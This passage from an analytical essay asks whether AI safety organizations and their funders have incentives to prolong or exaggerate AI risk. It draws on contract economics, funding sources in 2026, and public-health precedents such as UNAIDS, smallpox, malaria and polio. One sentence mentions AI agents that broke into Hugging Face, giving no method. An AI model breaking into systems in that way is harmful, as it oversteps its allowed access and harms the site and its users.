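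*S* > (1 − *q*)*V* + *c*/(δλ).

The condition is the same whether the organization is considering working hard for one year or every year. The first term on the right is the funding it loses by succeeding, and the second is roughly what it can expect to spend on effort before it succeeds.

With *b* = 1, *c* = 0.5, λ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, coasting is worth 10 if funding is completely secure (*q* = 0), and *S* must exceed 11.85, or nearly twelve years' surplus. If funding has a 30% chance of ending each year, coasting is worth only 2.70 and *S* must exceed 3.74. The reward for success must therefore be about three times as large when funding is secure.

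If a funder made every grant insecure, it would also cut short the work of people who never meant to stall. With *q* at 0.3, an organization that works hard every year has only a 59% chance of solving the problem before its money runs out, whereas with secure funding it would eventually solve it.

Stalling to protect funding also explains less when the problem is very hard. If λ is 0.01, *S* has to exceed 65.6 with secure funding and 57.4 with *q* at 0.3, and nearly all of that is the cost of effort. People with a 1% chance of solving a problem put very little of their future funding at risk by trying. They may still be tempted to do little, but mainly to avoid the effort rather than to keep the problem alive.

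*S* includes any bonus, the credit for success, the jobs that follow and, above all, how much the staff care about the outcome. If a policy analyst's surplus is $40,000 a year, the threshold of 11.85 times that surplus is $474,000. Somebody who sincerely believes that AI could kill their children would give up more than that to prevent it. With a 1% chance of success the threshold is $2.6 million, and a parent might well value their children's lives at more than that too. People who fear a catastrophe may therefore have no reason to stall, so Alexander's evidence of sincerity counts against this version of the charge.

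The model covers effort but not reporting, however. People who fear a catastrophe have every reason to work hard to prevent it, but they also want more money for that work. Because a frightening report may bring in money, their fear can also tempt them to exaggerate.

### Paying for research that the funder cannot watch

Economists have studied richer versions of this problem, mostly with venture capital and research contracts in mind. Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, modelled a funder who pays for experiments but cannot see whether the researcher carries them out. The better the researcher's prospects after a failure, the more the funder has to offer for effort now, which is the effect of (1 − *q*)*V* in the simple model. Hörner and Samuelson found that the funder may therefore hold back money to make continuing less attractive. The most efficient arrangements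 get as much experimentation as possible at the start and then switch to the worst terms available. Holding back money has a drawback in AI safety, because a funder who thinks there are only a few years left can't let one go to waste.

In Green and Taylor's *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (2016), a project has several stages and only the researcher knows how far along it is. The best contract guarantees funding up to a certain date. A researcher who reports progress by then gets a short, firm deadline for finishing. One who reports none goes on probation, during which the funder ends the project at random, at a constant rate, until the researcher reports progress. The short deadline discourages lying, because a researcher who falsely claims to be halfway will probably run out of time. This contract could work for testing software, which a funder can try out on delivery.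 It would work much less well for a method of making AI models honest, because the funder may be unable to tell whether the finished method works.

Madsen's *Designing Deadlines* (2022) comes closest to the charge against safety organizations. It models a firm that runs a project of uncertain scope on the advice of an expert who knows more than the firm does and wants to stay employed. Madsen's solution combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as it approaches, so the expert loses money by prolonging the project. In AI safety, however, the same payments would reward someone for announcing too early that a model was safe. A funder could easily replace an incentive to sustain the problem with an incentive to give reassurance.

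A funder also has to carry out its threats. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues model projects that overrun. In their model, the sponsor ideally responds to late setbacks by choosing at random between cancelling and extending the project, but a sponsor who cannot commit to that grants more time. The *q* that matters is therefore the one grantees have learned to expect, so a foundation that has never refused a renewal has a *q* of about zero, regardless of its guidelines.

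These contracts are complicated because the funder lacks several kinds of information at once. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models a funder who cannot observe the researcher's ability, effort or private discoveries about whether the project is any good. It shows that only the combination generally prevents an efficient contract. A foundation that knows a group's abilities well, perhaps from earlier work, may therefore need less elaborate terms. The close personal ties that critics find suspicious can be useful here, though they also make it harder to stop funding a group.

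### Experts who diagnose and treat

A patient who recovers after an operation usually cannot tell whether they would have recovered without it. Economists call services like this credence goods, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The same expert diagnoses the problem and sells the treatment, and the buyer may never find out whether the treatment was necessary, so the expert has an opportunity to recommend more than the buyer needs.

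In a study published in 1993, Gianfranco Domenighetti and colleagues looked for signs of unnecessary surgery in the Swiss canton of Ticino. They compared the operations that the general public had with those of doctors, who should be harder to mislead about surgery. The public had every common operation in the study more often than doctors did, except appendectomy. Unnecessary surgery would explain the difference, but doctors may also avoid operations because they have seen so many.

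An AI company that adopts an expensive safeguard and sees no disaster can't easily tell whether it needed the safeguard, much as a patient who recovers after surgery can't easily tell whether the operation was necessary. A nonprofit that both measures a danger and applies for grants to reduce it is like a surgeon who recommends operations and profits from performing them. One remedy is to have different people diagnose and treat, though this loses some expertise because those who understand a danger best are often working on it. Another is to give the expert the same profit whatever the diagnosis. A fixed fee does this for a single report, but not if the evaluator expects an alarming report to bring more grants or a reassuring one to bring more work from the same developer.

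### Officials and their budgets

*Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), by William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the US Defense Department, gives the best-known account of why government bodies grow. Niskanen argued that a bureau head's pay, power, reputation and patronage all tend to rise with the bureau's budget, so the head tries to make the budget as large as possible. The legislature doesn't know what the service costs, so the bureau can offer a whole programme at a take-it-or-leave-it price. In Niskanen's simplest case, the bureau produces up to twice the efficient amount.

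Niskanen's theory predicts that a bureau will do too much of its job, not that it will leave the problem unsolved. A fire brigade would buy too many engines, but it would still put out fires. A government AI institute would test too many models, too thoroughly, and ask for more staff each year.

Critics soon questioned whether officials gain much from a big budget. Migué and Bélanger (1974) pointed out that officials cannot enjoy money they have to spend on the service, so they should care about the surplus. Niskanen later largely agreed. The *b* in the stalling model also counts only this surplus. Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials would often rather run a small, expert unit close to ministers than a large organization full of routine work. Johnson and Libecap (1989) found little connection between the growth of American federal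 agencies and their employees' salaries.

An investigator looking at a government AI institute should therefore be careful about using its total budget to judge what its officials gain. A larger budget would do little for them if most of it went on computing power. They might gain more from interesting work or a minister's attention, neither of which appears in the accounts.

### Where the money came from in 2026

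The largest philanthropic source of AI safety funding is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*) and was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of this goes to global health and animal welfare. In 2024 it committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research (Longterm Wiki, *Dustin Moskovitz*). The sums have grown quickly since, and in November 2025 a single grant of $36 million went to Redwood Research. OpenAI later brought in Redwood and one other organization to analyse how AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

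Pollard reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally. If that nonprofit is Good Ventures and Bass's unconfirmed figure of $7.7 billion is right, the stake could pay for nearly four years of Coefficient Giving's grants at the 2026 rate. The couple no longer profit personally from the stake, but the money available for grants still depends on Anthropic's share price.

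Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 will probably matter more than that stake. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires, and the company matches their gifts of shares with more shares. Most of this money hasn't arrived, since many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that new AI fortunes could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI also floated and donors spent a tenth of their assets each year. He said he had "basically no idea" how much of it would reach his own organization.

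Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% is worth $75 billion. If that valuation were also the baseline, a 50% rise would more than double the fund's value, to about $158 billion (7% of $2.25 trillion). The stated examples of how the fund could be used are large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, so AI safety groups may receive little of it. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two flotations to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

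Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Safety groups' funding does depend on those valuations, but this doesn't simply reward them for raising alarm. If AI turned out to be a disappointment, the groups would lose both their donors' wealth and their reason for existing. If AI became powerful and proved easy to control, the donors would be richer than ever but could give their money to other causes, such as fighting malaria. The groups do best if AI is powerful, still worrying, and legal to sell. They would do badly if governments shut the AI companies down because of the danger.

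These donations therefore give safety groups a reason to recommend tests and standards rather than a ban. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the movement as a whole. One could test it by comparing grants to groups that want to halt AI development with grants to groups that want to monitor it, and checking whether the balance changed as the donors' shareholdings grew. The second check is needed because donors who sincerely think a ban is unworkable would also favour the monitoring groups.

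### What each kind of organization stands to lose

In-house safety teams have the least to gain if a problem persists. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. If a researcher held $5 million in shares and solving a safety problem raised the price by 10%, the researcher would gain $500,000. The gain would be the same if investors merely believed that somebody had solved the problem. The head of the team might lose staff and computing power to other departments if the danger looked small, but the gain in shares would usually outweigh that loss. Anthropic's founders are in the same position on a larger scale. Even after giving away 80% of their shares, they would each keep an average of about $4 billion in shares at the offer price.

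Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes some protection against this incentive. The company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. These measures may restrain the board, but they don't remove the financial interest of a researcher who owns shares.

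In 2023 the British government set up what became the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million. Career civil servants can usually move to another department when a unit closes, which keeps their *b* low. The institute's leaders have more to lose, because their influence depends on ministers continuing to think AI safety is important. Their *q* may also depend little on their work, since a new government can change an institute's task whether or not it has finished the old one.

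Independent evaluators can prosper even when no disaster is expected. Companies kept hiring auditors after accounting became respectable, and people might still want every new model tested if AI were safe. An evaluator depends more on continued doubt about whether models are safe than on actual danger, so it would lose most from a reliable test that anybody could run. An investigator could check whether the evaluator publishes its methods and helps others use them.

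In theory, advocacy nonprofits gain the most if the problem persists, especially small ones devoted to a single danger. If the danger proved small, they would lose their donors, and their leaders would have trouble moving into other work. A research nonprofit with good engineers has less to lose. But money doesn't explain how every such group began. According to Campos and Schiff, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started in 2000 to speed up the development of human-level AI, and turned to its dangers in 2005 after the staff realized that it might do great harm. At the time, the field had modest funding from a small number of private donors.

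A grant-maker with several causes can move its money if one of them shrinks. In July 2026, for instance, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion. Moving its AI specialists to malaria work would be harder than redirecting its grants. The foundation's reputation is also at stake. Berger told Smith that its early bets on AI safety now "look quite prescient", and evidence that the risk was small would embarrass the foundation, though it would still have other causes to fund.

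### Whether well-paid staff need the problem to last

Many safety researchers could earn more elsewhere. In 2025 the British institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while Anthropic's safety research posts often started at around $300,000, excluding shares. Berger told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. Counting only money, such people have a negative *b*: they would be better off if their employer closed and they took the other job. With *b* at zero and the other numbers as before, *S* needs to exceed only 1.85, however secure the funding.

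Researchers who take a pay cut must be getting something else that they value at least as much as the lost salary. The hope of preventing a catastrophe belongs in *S*, because it gives them a reason to finish the job. Clever colleagues, freedom to choose their own projects and a sense of being at the centre of history belong in *b*, because the researchers would lose them if the problem were solved. Either kind of benefit could explain why they accept a low salary, so accepting one is weaker evidence about their motives than defenders of the field tend to think.

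Job offers from outside the organization can also depend on the same problem. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the foundation after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model. Carlsmith had spent some of those years leading a team that investigated the stakes of advanced AI. So even a specialist in arguments about AI risk can get a job at a leading company, though probably only while companies take the risk seriously.

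Staff turnover changes an organization's incentives over time. People with the best offers tend to leave, and those who stay are a mix of those who care most about the danger and those with nowhere better to go. An investigator can learn a good deal about a particular organization from where its former employees went. If many now do ordinary software work, their old colleagues probably don't need the problem to last, but if nearly all moved to other AI safety organizations, the leavers' careers still depend on it.

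## What public health organizations did when their disease declined

What people would lose by succeeding shows only how they might be tempted to behave. Diseases provide some of the best evidence of what they actually do, because doctors count cases and many health organizations deal with a single disease. Since the 1950s, organizations whose disease was in decline have closed, taken up another problem, fought to stay open and, in one disastrous case, stopped too early.

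### The March of Dimes after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, soon known as the March of Dimes, in 1938. By 1955 it had spent $233 million on care for polio patients. It also paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine research and for the 1954 trial, which involved about 1.8 million children. Before anyone knew the result, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, committed $9 million to buying the vaccine so that manufacturers would start making it. The vaccine worked, and American polio cases fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,500 in 1957.

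The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis risked $9 million to end polio sooner, so it probably didn't want the disease to persist. But its president, Basil O'Connor, didn't close the foundation afterwards. In July 1958, 20 years after its founding, it announced that it would take up birth defects and arthritis. It soon dropped arthritis, but the foundation still exists 68 years after the announcement.

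The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation just before the change, at its own request, and published the results in *The Volunteers* (1957). Michels would have predicted that the foundation's goal would be displaced, and Sills wanted to know why it had not been. He attributed this partly to how the foundation divided its work. Local chapters kept about half of the money they raised and spent it on local patients, so volunteers could see what the money did, while the national office controlled research. Sills also found that some volunteers already expected the foundation to take on another disease. He compared it with older organizations that had outlasted their first purposes, such as the Red Cross and the YMCA, and thought that an organization's survival depended on finding new goals that its community cared about.

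In 1958, O'Connor had a network of about 3,000 chapters that was very good at raising money for sick children, and birth defects were a cause that suited it. The new goal has produced benefits. For example, the foundation campaigned for folic acid, which prevents some defects of the spine and brain and which the United States has required in enriched flour since 1998. But birth defects are such a broad problem that the foundation is unlikely to face the same decision again. The National Tuberculosis Association made a similar change when antibiotics reduced tuberculosis, and is now the American Lung Association.

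### Two programmes that closed

The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980 and wound the campaign down. The campaign cost about $300 million, two-thirds of which came from the countries where smallpox was still spreading.

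The biology of smallpox made its eradication unusually easy to confirm. The virus has no animal host, so it could not persist in animals once people stopped catching it. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a rash that a villager could recognize from a picture card. WHO required at least two years of active searching after a country's last known case, sent outside experts to check, and offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a real case. Staff could not have kept the programme going for long by claiming that people were still catching smallpox, because they would have had to identify a patient.

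The staff also had little reason to try. Many were on loan from national health services, such as the US Centers for Disease Control, and went back to their jobs. Others could move within WHO, which had started a general childhood immunization programme in 1974. Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, left in 1977 to become dean of a school of public health. In the stalling model, these people had a small *b* and a very large *S*. A little smallpox work continues because laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus and WHO supervises research on it.

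In 1974, WHO, the World Bank and two other UN agencies started a programme in West Africa against river blindness, a disease caused by a parasitic worm that blackflies spread along fast rivers. The programme sprayed the rivers from aircraft to kill the flies' larvae. Because the adult worm can live in a person for around 15 years, the planners knew from the beginning that they would have to keep spraying until the worms already in people had died. That gave them a rough closing date based on the worm's lifespan rather than on a budget. The programme later added ivermectin, a drug that Merck donated. It closed in December 2002, after spending about $560 million in eleven countries and preventing an estimated 600,000 cases of blindness.

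The river blindness programme closed in 2002, although the worm that causes the disease still existed. The programme had aimed to reduce the disease until it no longer threatened public health, and to leave national health ministries able to deal with what remained. It employed mostly West Africans and handed over its work gradually. Treatment and some spraying continued until 2007 in Sierra Leone, where civil war had interrupted the work, and in a few other areas. A separate programme covered other African countries until 2015, and a third, for several neglected diseases, followed it. Each had its own budget and countries, and donors had to decide afresh whether to fund it, though a critic could still call them a chain of successors.

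### The UNAIDS estimate of 2007

Critics said that UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on HIV, had always overstated the size of the epidemic. This charge was much closer to the one against AI safety organizations.

In November 2006 UNAIDS estimated that 39.5 million people were living with HIV. A year later it cut that estimate by 6.8 million, or 17%, to 32.7 million, according to amfAR's *UNAIDS Revises Global HIV/AIDS Estimates* (2007), and put the 2007 total at 33.2 million. Nearly half of the cut came from India, where the estimate fell from 5.7 million to 2.5 million. PBS News Hour's *U.N. Report Reduces AIDS Estimates by Millions* (2007) reported that the estimate of new infections fell by over 40%. New infections now appeared to have peaked in the late 1990s and to have been falling for most of the time that UNAIDS had described a growing epidemic.

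James Chin, an epidemiologist who once ran WHO's AIDS statistics office, had already said much of this. In *The AIDS Pandemic*, he accused UNAIDS of inflating its estimates to "dramatize the epidemic" and attract donors, according to KFF Health News' *Books Accuse UNAIDS of Inflating HIV Prevalence Estimates To Increase Donor Funding*. His account of the motive varied. In August 2007 he wrote of a "fine line" between lying with numbers and using the top of a range that rests on thin evidence. Two months later he told Winn (2007), in *African AIDS Statistics Overblown, Experts Say*, that he saw nothing sinister. In this second account, the estimates drifted too high because AIDS programmes took great care not to underestimate, as activists tended to accuse anyone who wanted to revise the statistics of trying to cut funding.

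UNAIDS had a technical explanation. Testing a whole population is expensive, so health workers had mostly tested pregnant women at clinics, often in cities, along with groups at high risk such as sex workers. Statisticians extrapolated from these results to the whole country. HIV was usually more common in cities than in villages, so the totals were too high. Newer surveys avoided this bias by testing people in randomly chosen households, though many people refused the test or were out. A medical journal paper, *Is the HIV burden in India being overestimated?* (2006), had already reported that in one southern district the official method gave a figure two to three times as high as a population survey did.

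Chin pointed out that 20 of the 22 household surveys completed by October 2007 had forced large reductions in HIV estimates. Both deliberate inflation and a biased method would produce errors in one direction, so what UNAIDS did once it had better data is more useful evidence.

UNAIDS acted fairly quickly on India. Early results from a big household survey arrived by March 2007, and UNAIDS helped the Indian government set up a group to work out new estimates. India published them in July, and the global figure followed in November. UNAIDS also made a change it could have put off, raising its estimate of how long an untreated person lived after infection from an average of nine years to eleven, as new studies suggested. Because surveys fixed the number of infected people, longer survival meant that fewer people must be catching the virus each year. Daniel Halperin, a Harvard researcher who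 had criticized the estimates, said this made the agency's job "a lot harder" and that it could have split the difference at ten. His remark appears in a New York Times report that erichorning1 (2013) reposted as *un agency denies inflating cases of hiv*.

UNAIDS's public statements were less impressive. In the first week of June 2007, its statisticians met Indian and foreign experts to discuss how to re-estimate the Indian epidemic. On 7 June, in a speech in South Africa, its director, Peter Piot, called the claim that UNAIDS overestimated the epidemic "denialist", a word usually used for people who deny that HIV causes AIDS. Four days later, UNAIDS's *Response to the book The AIDS Pandemic* (2007) denied that political or fundraising agendas influenced the agency's data, but added that it expected further adjustments. Piot may not have known about the Indian work, but his own staff were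 about to confirm the claim he was attacking people for making.

The correction was also slow outside India. Kevin De Cock of WHO said it was not clear until late 2003 that the estimates were probably too high, and the big revision came about four years after that. UNAIDS made smaller cuts in the meantime. But the Center for Global Development's *Do Figures Lie?* (2007) pointed out that when UNAIDS lowered its best estimate in 2006, it also began publishing ranges whose upper ends were above the old figures, and that hardly anyone noticed the reduction.

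Later estimates suggest that UNAIDS's figures were too high and Chin's 2007 estimate was too low. UNAIDS's *2025 Global HIV Factsheet* (2025) puts the number of people living with HIV in 2005 at 29.9 million, and UNAIDS (2026) gives 32.5 million for 2010. If the number rose steadily in between, it was about 30.4 million in 2006 and 30.9 million in 2007. The original 2006 figure was therefore about 30% too high, and the revised one about 7% too high. Chin's estimate in November 2007 was 25 million, about 19% too low. By June 2008 he was saying that the number was close to 30 million but probably below it, which was very nearly right, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN overstated Aids risk, says specialist* (2008). The later estimates also come from UNAIDS, but they rest on far more data. It is a bad sign that the entire range UNAIDS published in 2006, 34.1 to 47.1 million, was above the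 number its later estimates imply.

Chin was right that the number was much too high, but better surveys account for most of the correction, so lying isn't needed to explain it. The revision doesn't show whether officials were slower to question a high estimate than they would have been to question a low one. De Cock argued that falsifying the figures would have required too many people in too many places. That is a good answer to a charge of conspiracy but not to Chin's milder charge, since many people can prefer to err on the same side without discussing it.

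Elizabeth Pisani, an epidemiologist who worked on AIDS for a decade, gave the most damaging testimony, which concerned how the estimates were presented. Pisani rejected Chin's claim that experts deliberately overestimated the epidemic, and distinguished between "making it up" and "beating it up". But she admitted that she and her colleagues consciously presented the figures "in their worst light" to alarm people and raise money for prevention, according to *Nasty to be nice* (2008), the Mail & Guardian's review of her book. The reviewer found the distinction self-serving. It still matters to an investigator, because an audit of the data would have found nothing wrong with an honest estimate that a press officer then used to frighten people. An investigator would have had to compare the data with the press release to see how the figures had been used.

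Such exaggeration can do harm even when the cause is good. Chin complained that UNAIDS had encouraged governments to spend billions on warning people who were at very little risk. Helen Epstein, a writer on AIDS in Africa, thought the agency had overrated the danger of an epidemic in Asia while missing how the virus was spreading in eastern and southern Africa. The Center for Global Development was less worried about the total number of people with HIV worldwide, because it has little to do with whether a particular measure is worth paying for. Educating sex workers in Chad, for example, cost an estimated $6 to $30 per infection prevented. The Center thought the real scandal was that donors had paid for prevention for twenty years with so little research on whether it worked.

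Chin and Halperin told the Associated Press that officials might be reluctant to admit to lower numbers because funding could fall (Cheng 2007). But funding did not fall. In July 2008 the US Congress authorized $48 billion over five years for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria abroad, about three times what it had promised in 2003.

### The attempt to close UNAIDS

In September 2025, with the UN very short of money, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed to "sunset" UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and move its expertise into other UN bodies. UNAIDS already had a slower plan. In June 2025 its board had agreed to cut the secretariat's staff by more than half, with more changes after 2027 and a possible end in 2030, according to Devex's *UNAIDS faces uncertain future amid UN reform push*. The organizations that represent patients and campaigners on the board objected strongly to the faster plan.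 "Preserving UNAIDS is not about protecting an institution," they wrote in *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset*.

In April 2026, the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026) still gave closing UNAIDS as the objective and scheduled a decision by the UN's Economic and Social Council for November. On 26 October the UNAIDS board unanimously rejected closure and asked its chair to inform the council, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. The board chose a smaller "hub" that would handle advocacy, coordination, data and support for community groups, while the eleven UN agencies that sponsor the programme would take over more of the technical work. By then UNAIDS had cut its staff from 608 to 294, and its secretariat's budget for 2026 was $85.1 million, according to *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan,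 2026).

The board's vote to save UNAIDS fits the Shirky principle, and the coalition that fought for it looks rather like Meyer and Zucker's dependents, but the vote would be better evidence of self-preservation if the targets for ending AIDS had been met. Ending AIDS as a public health threat is usually defined as a 90% fall in both new infections and deaths between 2010 and 2030. In June 2026, Xinhua's *UN General Assembly adopts political declaration on HIV/AIDS* (2026) reported that infections had fallen by 43% and deaths by 56% since 2010. UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) reports 1.2 million new infections and 570,000 deaths in 2025. International funding for HIV also dropped by 18% that year, which was another reason to keep a coordinator.

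The number of people living with HIV is the figure most often quoted about the disease, but it is a poor guide to when an organization should close. It has risen by roughly 10 million since 2007, to about 41 million, largely because treatment keeps people alive. A fundraiser can present that total as a growing crisis when it partly reflects a success. New infections and deaths are much better measures of whether UNAIDS is still needed.

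### Leaving malaria too early

WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide in 1955, although it left out most of tropical Africa, where the disease was worst. The plan was to spray the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT for a few years, until so few people carried the parasite that mosquitoes could no longer pass it on. Health workers would then find and treat the remaining cases. The campaign had to move quickly because mosquitoes were already becoming resistant to DDT. Its supporters told donors that it would be a large but short expense that would save money permanently.

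WHO's malaria eradication campaign worked very well in some places. Europe got rid of malaria, and Sri Lanka went from around 3 million cases a year in the 1940s to 17 in 1963. Sri Lanka then stopped most of its spraying, and in 1969 it had more than 500,000 cases. India went from about 100,000 cases in 1965 to more than 6 million in 1976. By then the United States, which had provided most of WHO's special malaria fund, had lost interest. In 1969 WHO conceded that eradication was not yet possible everywhere and told countries to control the disease instead.

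Resistance to insecticides and drugs explains part of malaria's return, but money and attention mattered more. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen et al., 2012) found 75 times since the 1930s that malaria came back after a country had reduced it. Researchers attributed 68 of these resurgences at least partly to weakened control programmes, most often weakened by a lack of funds. The review looked only for resurgences, so it doesn't show how often countries cut their programmes without one. Still, it is strong evidence that the spraying governments were cutting had kept case numbers low.

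The campaign had also damaged its own field. Young scientists saw no future in studying a disease they expected to vanish, and governments stopped training malaria specialists, so few were available when the disease returned. In 1963, when Sri Lanka had only 17 cases, an expert who warned against ending spraying there would have sounded like someone protecting their job.

### Polio's long last stage

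In 1988, when there were an estimated 350,000 cases of polio a year, WHO and its partners set out to eradicate the disease by 2000. Wild poliovirus paralysed six people worldwide in 2021, but in 2024 it paralysed 99, nearly all in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also regain its strength where few children are immune, and it now paralyses more people than the wild virus does. The programme has spent over $20 billion and missed several deadlines. It now plans to certify the end of wild polio in 2027 and of vaccine-derived polio in 2029.

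Polio is much harder to finish than smallpox because most people who catch it have no obvious symptoms. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so six paralysed children imply about 1,200 infections. A district with 200 infections has a 37% chance of no paralysis at all, since (199/200)^200 is about 0.37. The delays could still easily look like stalling to an outsider. The eradication programme has been nearly finished for 25 years, and each missed deadline leads to another appeal for money. It still needs close to $1 billion a year, and for a long time it supplied about a fifth of WHO's budget, including the salaries of many people who also did other work. Continuing to vaccinate and search for the virus after cases reach zero is good practice, but staff who wanted to keep the programme going would do the same.

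Case counts and missed deadlines therefore can't distinguish a hard problem from a stalling organization, but other evidence can. Polio has lasted longest where vaccinators can't reach children. The Taliban have banned door-to-door vaccination in much of Afghanistan, and gunmen in Pakistan have killed scores of vaccinators and the police who guard them. If staff were stalling to keep their jobs, one would expect delays in safe, well-run countries too, yet India, which many experts had expected to be the last country with polio, has had no wild cases since 2011. The programme also tests sewage to detect the virus before anyone is paralysed, and compares the genes of different samples to trace outbreaks to their source. In 2010 it set up an independent monitoring board, whose published reports have harshly criticized its management.

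The polio eradication programme also made ordinary mistakes. In 2016 it removed one of the three types of poliovirus from the oral vaccine, and large outbreaks of that type followed. A review that the programme commissioned called the switch a failure. The mistake prolonged the programme's work, but it isn't evidence that the programme intended to do so.

### What decided the outcome, and how AI compares

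The organizations that closed could show that they had finished. Smallpox cases could fall to zero and stay there without further effort. The river blindness programme could not get to zero, but it had a measurable target and a good estimate of how long the worms would live. AI safety organizations have few such measures so far, except perhaps for some narrow dangers, and each new model can bring back a danger that developers had dealt with in the last one. In that respect AI risk is closer to malaria, which returned when people stopped controlling it. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, much as mosquitoes adapted to DDT.

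Winding down was easier because the staff had other jobs to go to. Smallpox doctors returned to their health services, and West African ministries took on work that their own citizens had been doing. AI safety engineers could also find other jobs easily, but many of the field's policy specialists and charity heads could not. Few organizations are ready to take over AI safety work. If an independent evaluator closed today, its tests would mostly pass to AI companies, which have an incentive to report reassuring results, or to government institutes, which can't match the companies' salaries.

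The March of Dimes could move to a new cause easily because it had something valuable that was not specific to polio. Some AI safety organizations are in the same position, since people who are good at testing AI models for one danger can test them for another. A charity devoted to preventing human extinction would have more trouble changing causes, because its supporters gave money specifically for that purpose.

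Malaria control lost its funding because donors expected quick success and stopped paying when it didn't come, or when it seemed to have come already. This could happen to AI safety. Several of its leaders have warned of catastrophe within a few years, and if none occurs, donors may conclude either that the danger was imaginary or that somebody has dealt with it. Before withdrawing, a funder should find out whether the lack of harm depends on work that would stop without the money, which was also the important question in Sri Lanka in 1963.

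The comparison has one large gap, because nobody seriously doubted that these diseases were dangerous. All of them had already killed or disabled enormous numbers of people. Many critics of AI safety, by contrast, think the catastrophe it exists to prevent was never likely. The closest case is UNAIDS, which overestimated the number of infected people by about 30%. It eventually corrected the figure, but it still had some 30 million infected people to work for.

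## What happened to government agencies whose task shrank

A charity whose disease disappears has to persuade its donors to keep giving, but a government agency keeps its budget until a minister or legislature takes it away, so one might expect it to outlast its task by many years. Political scientists have tried to measure how long agencies last, and the two best-known counts differ widely.

### How often agencies end

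Herbert Kaufman made the first count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 agencies he listed inside the American executive departments in 1923, only 27 (15%) no longer existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997 (59%, although the article prints 62%). Many of Lewis's agencies were young, so these percentages understate the difference in how quickly agencies ended. About 0.33% of Kaufman's agencies ended each year, compared with about 3.8% of Lewis's.

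Much of the difference comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman started with agencies that already existed in 1923, many of which did things every government does, such as collecting taxes. He missed any that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, as most of the New Deal's emergency bodies did. He admitted that his list favoured continuity. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal bodies that began between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007.

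Lewis also defined endings broadly, counting an agency as ended if its name, place in government and functions had all changed, even if some of its staff and work carried on elsewhere. In the mid-1990s, for example, Congress abolished both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service. More than 1,200 people at the Bureau of Mines lost their jobs, whereas most of the service's biologists moved to the Geological Survey. Both agencies ended by Lewis's definition, but most of the biologists kept their salaries and their subject, which is what the Shirky principle is about.

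The causes Lewis found were mostly political. An agency's risk of ending rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled if control of both the White House and Congress had passed from one party to the other since the agency began. British ministers seem to behave similarly. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied UK executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close those that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than the rest.

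Neither Kaufman nor Lewis recorded whether an agency's problem had shrunk, so their counts can't show how agencies behave when it does. The New Deal figures are slightly better evidence. The eight bodies that handed out emergency relief lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 years for the other 55. The end of the Depression probably explains at least part of the difference. Hostility between the parties doesn't, because Democrats closed most of the New Deal bodies that ended. But bodies created by executive order were just as short-lived, and the two groups may overlap.

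### The board that argued for its own closure

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which American cities and what they could charge. Airlines that flew only within California were outside its control, and in 1965 the law professor Michael Levine showed that their fares were about half those on similar interstate routes. Regulated airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, and their planes flew half empty.

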